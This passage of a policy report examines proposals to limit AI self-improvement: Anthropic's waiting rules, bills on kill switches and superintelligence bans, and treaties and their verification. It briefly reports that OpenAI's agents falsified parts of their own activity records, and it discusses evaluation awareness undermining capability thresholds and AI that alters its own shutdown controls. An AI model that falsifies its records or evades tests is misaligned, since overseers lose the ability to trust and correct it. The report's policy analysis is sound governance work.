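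Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. A prospectus filed on 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic would delay pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, but it doesn't show how the company will decide in January whether the work is good enough.

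The essay also introduced a rule aimed at the self-improvement loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a longer wait to become law.

The rule sets a minimum for one part of the generation time, the quantity Ord thinks matters most, but two weeks is short. If new models arrived every six weeks, roughly the pace of Anthropic's recent unreleased ones, and all research waited for the latest model, the rule would lengthen each cycle to eight weeks and slow the loop by a quarter. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The greatest benefit may be that safety staff have two weeks to study a model before it influences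 its successor.

Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The boundary is often unclear. A tool that finds errors in training data could make a model both safer and more capable, and employees under pressure to finish the next model would have a reason to classify it as safety work.

### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, suggested a stricter restraint in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argues that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the arrangement would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model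 for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He does not want a slowdown himself, but argues that a company that calls for one and has the best model should start with its own research.

The proposal would stop the leading company from using its best model to build its next one, but the best available models could still improve. A company in second place could use the top model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and face the restriction, and another company could use its model the same way. The leader could also keep improving with its human researchers and older models. So the restriction might mainly help other companies catch up, and closer competition could make each company less willing to wait.

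A company could also avoid the restriction by keeping its best model out of the rankings. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered several models that nobody outside the company could use, and a rule based on public rankings would have missed them. Opening the top model to everyone is also risky if the model is good at hacking. The proposal is more persuasive as a way to share power than as a way to slow the self-improvement loop.

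### Voluntary rules under competition

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready when its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge to pause.

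Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective problem. According to its current policy, if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable for a company whose competitors are close behind and less careful. But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic also dropped the pledge before it had faced this choice, since its policy says the situation "has not yet arisen".

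The conditional promises that replaced the pledge depend on information that companies tend to keep secret. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that those competitors can show their own risks are contained. A competitor making the same promise would need similar evidence about Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but supporting it publicly did not require them to give one another any means of checking.

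Companies can also rewrite their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of the four revisions changed how it defines the threshold for automated research. It published and explained each change, which is much better than changing the rules silently. Still, a limit is a weak constraint if the company can redefine it as it gets close.

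The rules have still had some effect, though they have done more to bring out information than to hold back development. Without a written threshold, METR would have had no standard for judging Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could not have announced that the threshold had been crossed. GovAI adds that such company policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

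A company's lead limits how long it can hold back on its own. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. Under the current policy, Anthropic's promise to wait ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, however much safety work remains.

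## Limits proposed in law and by treaty

A law could ease that problem by making competitors in the same country wait too, and a treaty could extend the wait to competitors abroad. The table lists the main existing rules and proposals, roughly from mildest to strictest. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps computers perform while training a model.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
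|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of some risk assessments | State attorney general | In force |
| Reporting rules proposed by Chan and colleagues | AI research ability at the frontier or above a set level | Report how far AI has automated research, possibly admit outside auditors | Governments and auditors | Proposal |
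| Amodei's speed limit | A new, much more capable frontier model | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one | A qualified agency | Outline for a law |
| Human Control Over AI Act | AI that recursively improves itself, or changes its own aims or shutdown controls | Stop until safeguards exist and an agency approves | A new federal agency | Announced in late September as a planned bill |
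| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training with at least 10^25 operations; superintelligence | Pause the first, never build the second | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee in both houses |
| Draft agreement led by the US and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Stop both and accept monitoring of chips | Member countries | No government has adopted it |

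### Reporting and inspection

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are mainly transparency laws. In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues cite all three and argue that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

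Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report standard figures on what drives the self-improvement loop, such as how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research. Other figures, including AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, would help show whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Companies would also report how they decide to expand a system's internal use, where the system influences important research decisions, how they oversee it, and any incidents.

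The figures on research computing would show whether Tadepalli is right that extra chips explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. A regulator with legal access could also read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, without revealing it to competitors.

Outside auditors could check the figures, and Chan and colleagues suggest placing some auditors permanently inside certain companies. They compare this to the practices of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and of the federal office that supervises national banks.

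Reporting does not slow AI development by itself, and it can come too late. A quarterly report covers roughly one generation if a company produces a new model every four months, but two if the cycle falls to six weeks. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance, because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Options include a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, a way for data centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and a rule that companies run some automated research systems only on networks with no outside connection.

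*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would not have fixed the main weakness in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents but took a long time to recognise that it should. A switch at the company also would not reach a copy running on somebody else's computers.

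### A speed limit

Amodei has asked for stronger laws several times in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. In September he called on companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". For instance, competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law.

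His essay of 30 November went further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, and require companies to assess risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally. For the self-improvement loop, he proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to help develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

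If all work on a successor has to wait for the new model, the number of generations a year is

12 / (*d* + *w*)

where *d* is the development time and *w* the wait, both in months. The effect grows as development gets faster:

| Development time | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4 | 3 |
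| Close to zero | No limit | 6 | 4 |

At today's pace of roughly four months, development takes up more of the cycle than the wait does. Once AI can build a successor in a few weeks, the wait becomes the main constraint. A 60-day wait would limit a company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast development gets. The real slowdown would be smaller, because work with the previous model could continue during the wait, as it can under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

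A minimum wait would rule out the infinite growth in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the generation time could no longer shrink to zero. But it would limit only the number of generations per year, not how much each one improves. If each of four generations a year brought as much progress as a whole year does now, AI would advance at four times today's pace. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation supports him on the waiting period, but Amodei would combine it with thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. These might limit the size of each step, but he has not proposed any values for them.

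The phrase "much more capable" also leaves room for evasion. Suppose the wait applied only to models at least 10% better than the last one on an agreed measure. A company that improved its model by 9% a month would never have to wait, yet its model would be 2.8 times as good after a year. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

### A ban until safeguards exist

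Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September, before introducing it. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

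The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or containment systems would face criminal penalties. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the July attack, so the law would need to distinguish a legitimate test from an offence.

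The proposal has little support among Republican leaders. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any limits would be voluntary. He had argued earlier that Congress knew less about the technology than the people building it.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of the American bills on 23 and 24 September. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any advanced system, or deploying one they had not yet released, while the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence was being set up. A system would generally count as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the department would adjust that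 number every year.

This threshold is a tenth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover models far behind today's best. Unless the full text has an exception, a ban on modifying such models would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Superintelligence would remain illegal. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal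 Agency* reprints a statement in which Casar lists "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" among the capabilities the bill would halt immediately.

Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a court action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

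The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won the November elections. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new majority makes a law on AI development more likely, though President Trump can still veto it. The Standard reports that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

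### Agreements between countries

Scientists proposed an international limit on self-improvement well before any of these bills. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing issued a non-binding joint statement that an AI system should copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out. The same limit would apply to a system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability.

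In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers listed self-improvement without human authorisation as one example of what governments might prohibit. With a few weeks left before that deadline, the United States and China have agreed only to hold a dialogue about AI risks. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

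IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna wants an enforceable treaty between the United States and China that would ban recursive self-improvement and allow monitoring of the leading AI companies. He suggests starting with a working group of American and Chinese engineers.

The most detailed draft of an international agreement goes much further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would cap the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would locate existing AI chips so that they could be monitored, and the limits would take effect in stages.

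The draft restricts research as well as computing power because better algorithms weaken a fixed cap. At the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, so a company could get an equally capable model well below the limit. The annual adjustment in the Sanders and Casar bill could solve this problem if the department lowered the threshold fast enough, but that would also extend the rules to many more universities and small companies each year.

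Chan and colleagues also recommend smaller steps that would not need a full treaty. Countries could share incident reports, agree to tell one another about early signs of an intelligence explosion, and rehearse their responses in war games. These measures would not limit anyone's research, but they might prevent a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack.

### What would count as self-improvement

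Any ban on self-improvement has to define the term. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so if the definition covers every contribution by AI to a better successor, Khanna's bill would outlaw normal work at the large AI companies. If it covers only AI that works without any people, a company could comply by leaving one person in charge. Khanna seems to have the narrower meaning in mind, since he told NBC that the term means AI that "can train itself" and that this is not yet possible. In that case, his ban would not affect most of the ways AI now speeds up AI development.

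*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, tries to separate routine AI development from true self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. Regulating how a company organises its research is probably more practical than deciding whether its AI "improves itself". For example, a law could let AI write training code that people review, but require a licence for any AI system that both makes changes and decides whether to keep them. An inspector could check this by looking at who has permission to approve changes. Because automatic evaluation is the normal method in the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the rule would also cover many harmless academic experiments, and would need an exemption for small models.

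The definition of superintelligence has similar problems. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their press release refers to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". Some people would argue that existing models already meet the first definition, but hardly anyone would say they meet the second, so companies whose existence depends on the definition need to know which one applies.

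The list of precursors is also broad. Taken literally, it would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI system that trained a small language model for Conitzer. A sensible ban would have to specify how capable the resulting system must be for the ban to apply.

According to their sponsors and news reports, none of these proposals requires a test for consciousness or any kind of self-awareness. Whether they apply depends on the size of a training run, what a system can do and how a company uses it. But a limit based on capabilities relies on tests, so evaluation awareness could weaken a legal threshold just as it weakens a company's own.

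### Approval and verification

The Beijing statement's requirement of human approval could become a formality. A company might ask one engineer to approve hundreds of changes a day, or present the safety case for a successor system in a form that nobody on the staff could evaluate.

Law can make approval more meaningful. Inspectors could plant known faults in the material and measure how many the approvers found. If the approvers missed most of them, the agency could suspend the company's licence to use AI for that kind of work. Amodei's waiting period also helps, because it gives approvers time before a new model affects its successor. Neither measure would be enough if the work became too difficult for any person to understand.

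How easily a rule can be verified depends greatly on what it limits. A large training run is fairly hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Automated research is much less visible from outside, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon. An inspector would need records of which model did which task and would have to trust them, but Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

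Within one country, auditors embedded in an AI company could interview staff and compare logs with the company's spending on chips. This is far harder between rival governments, since neither is likely to give the other's inspectors employee-like access to its best AI company. A treaty that caps training is therefore easier to verify than one that bans self-improvement, even though a ban on self-improvement is closer to what the treaty's supporters want. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools now, before any agreement needs them.

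### Competitors, favoured companies and lost benefits

The objection that other countries would overtake is strongest against rules that bind only one country. Amodei opposes a general halt partly for this reason, and wants any slowdown to be accompanied by controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and several of the leading open models are Chinese. If China is also about four months behind, a single 90-day delay could shrink the United States' lead by three-quarters.

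That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as fast if American ones slowed down, but they might not, because they learn partly from the leaders' models. Khanna adds that China's government has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control, perhaps stronger ones because it runs a more closed society. This is a guess, but a reasonable basis for negotiations. The Sanders and Casar bill would also direct the US government to seek an international ban, though Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory pause at home until other countries agree to one.

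Rules could also help the companies they are meant to restrain. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's case-by-case testing because nobody can yet reliably tell which models are dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

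Anthropic's record gives critics another reason for suspicion. In June the company published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which opposes any federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Yet Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported since then was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but doubts the company will lobby for it. Congress could test this by putting the essay's proposals into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

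Fixed rules leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case judgements. If every company has to wait 90 days, an official cannot easily exempt one of them as a favour. But the same wait then applies to a harmless model as to a dangerous one. Amodei's version leaves some discretion, because an agency could extend the wait and someone would have to decide what qualifies as safety work.

Slower progress would also delay whatever good AI might do. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring some benefits, including medical cures, years or decades sooner. Even a short delay could matter to people who are seriously ill now. Amodei thinks a delay is worthwhile, because an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. There are no good measurements of either the harm from delay or the reduction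 in risk.

The drawbacks of a law also depend on which AI it stops. Existing models would remain available under a waiting period. Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. But the bill's pause has no end date, and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A government could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.
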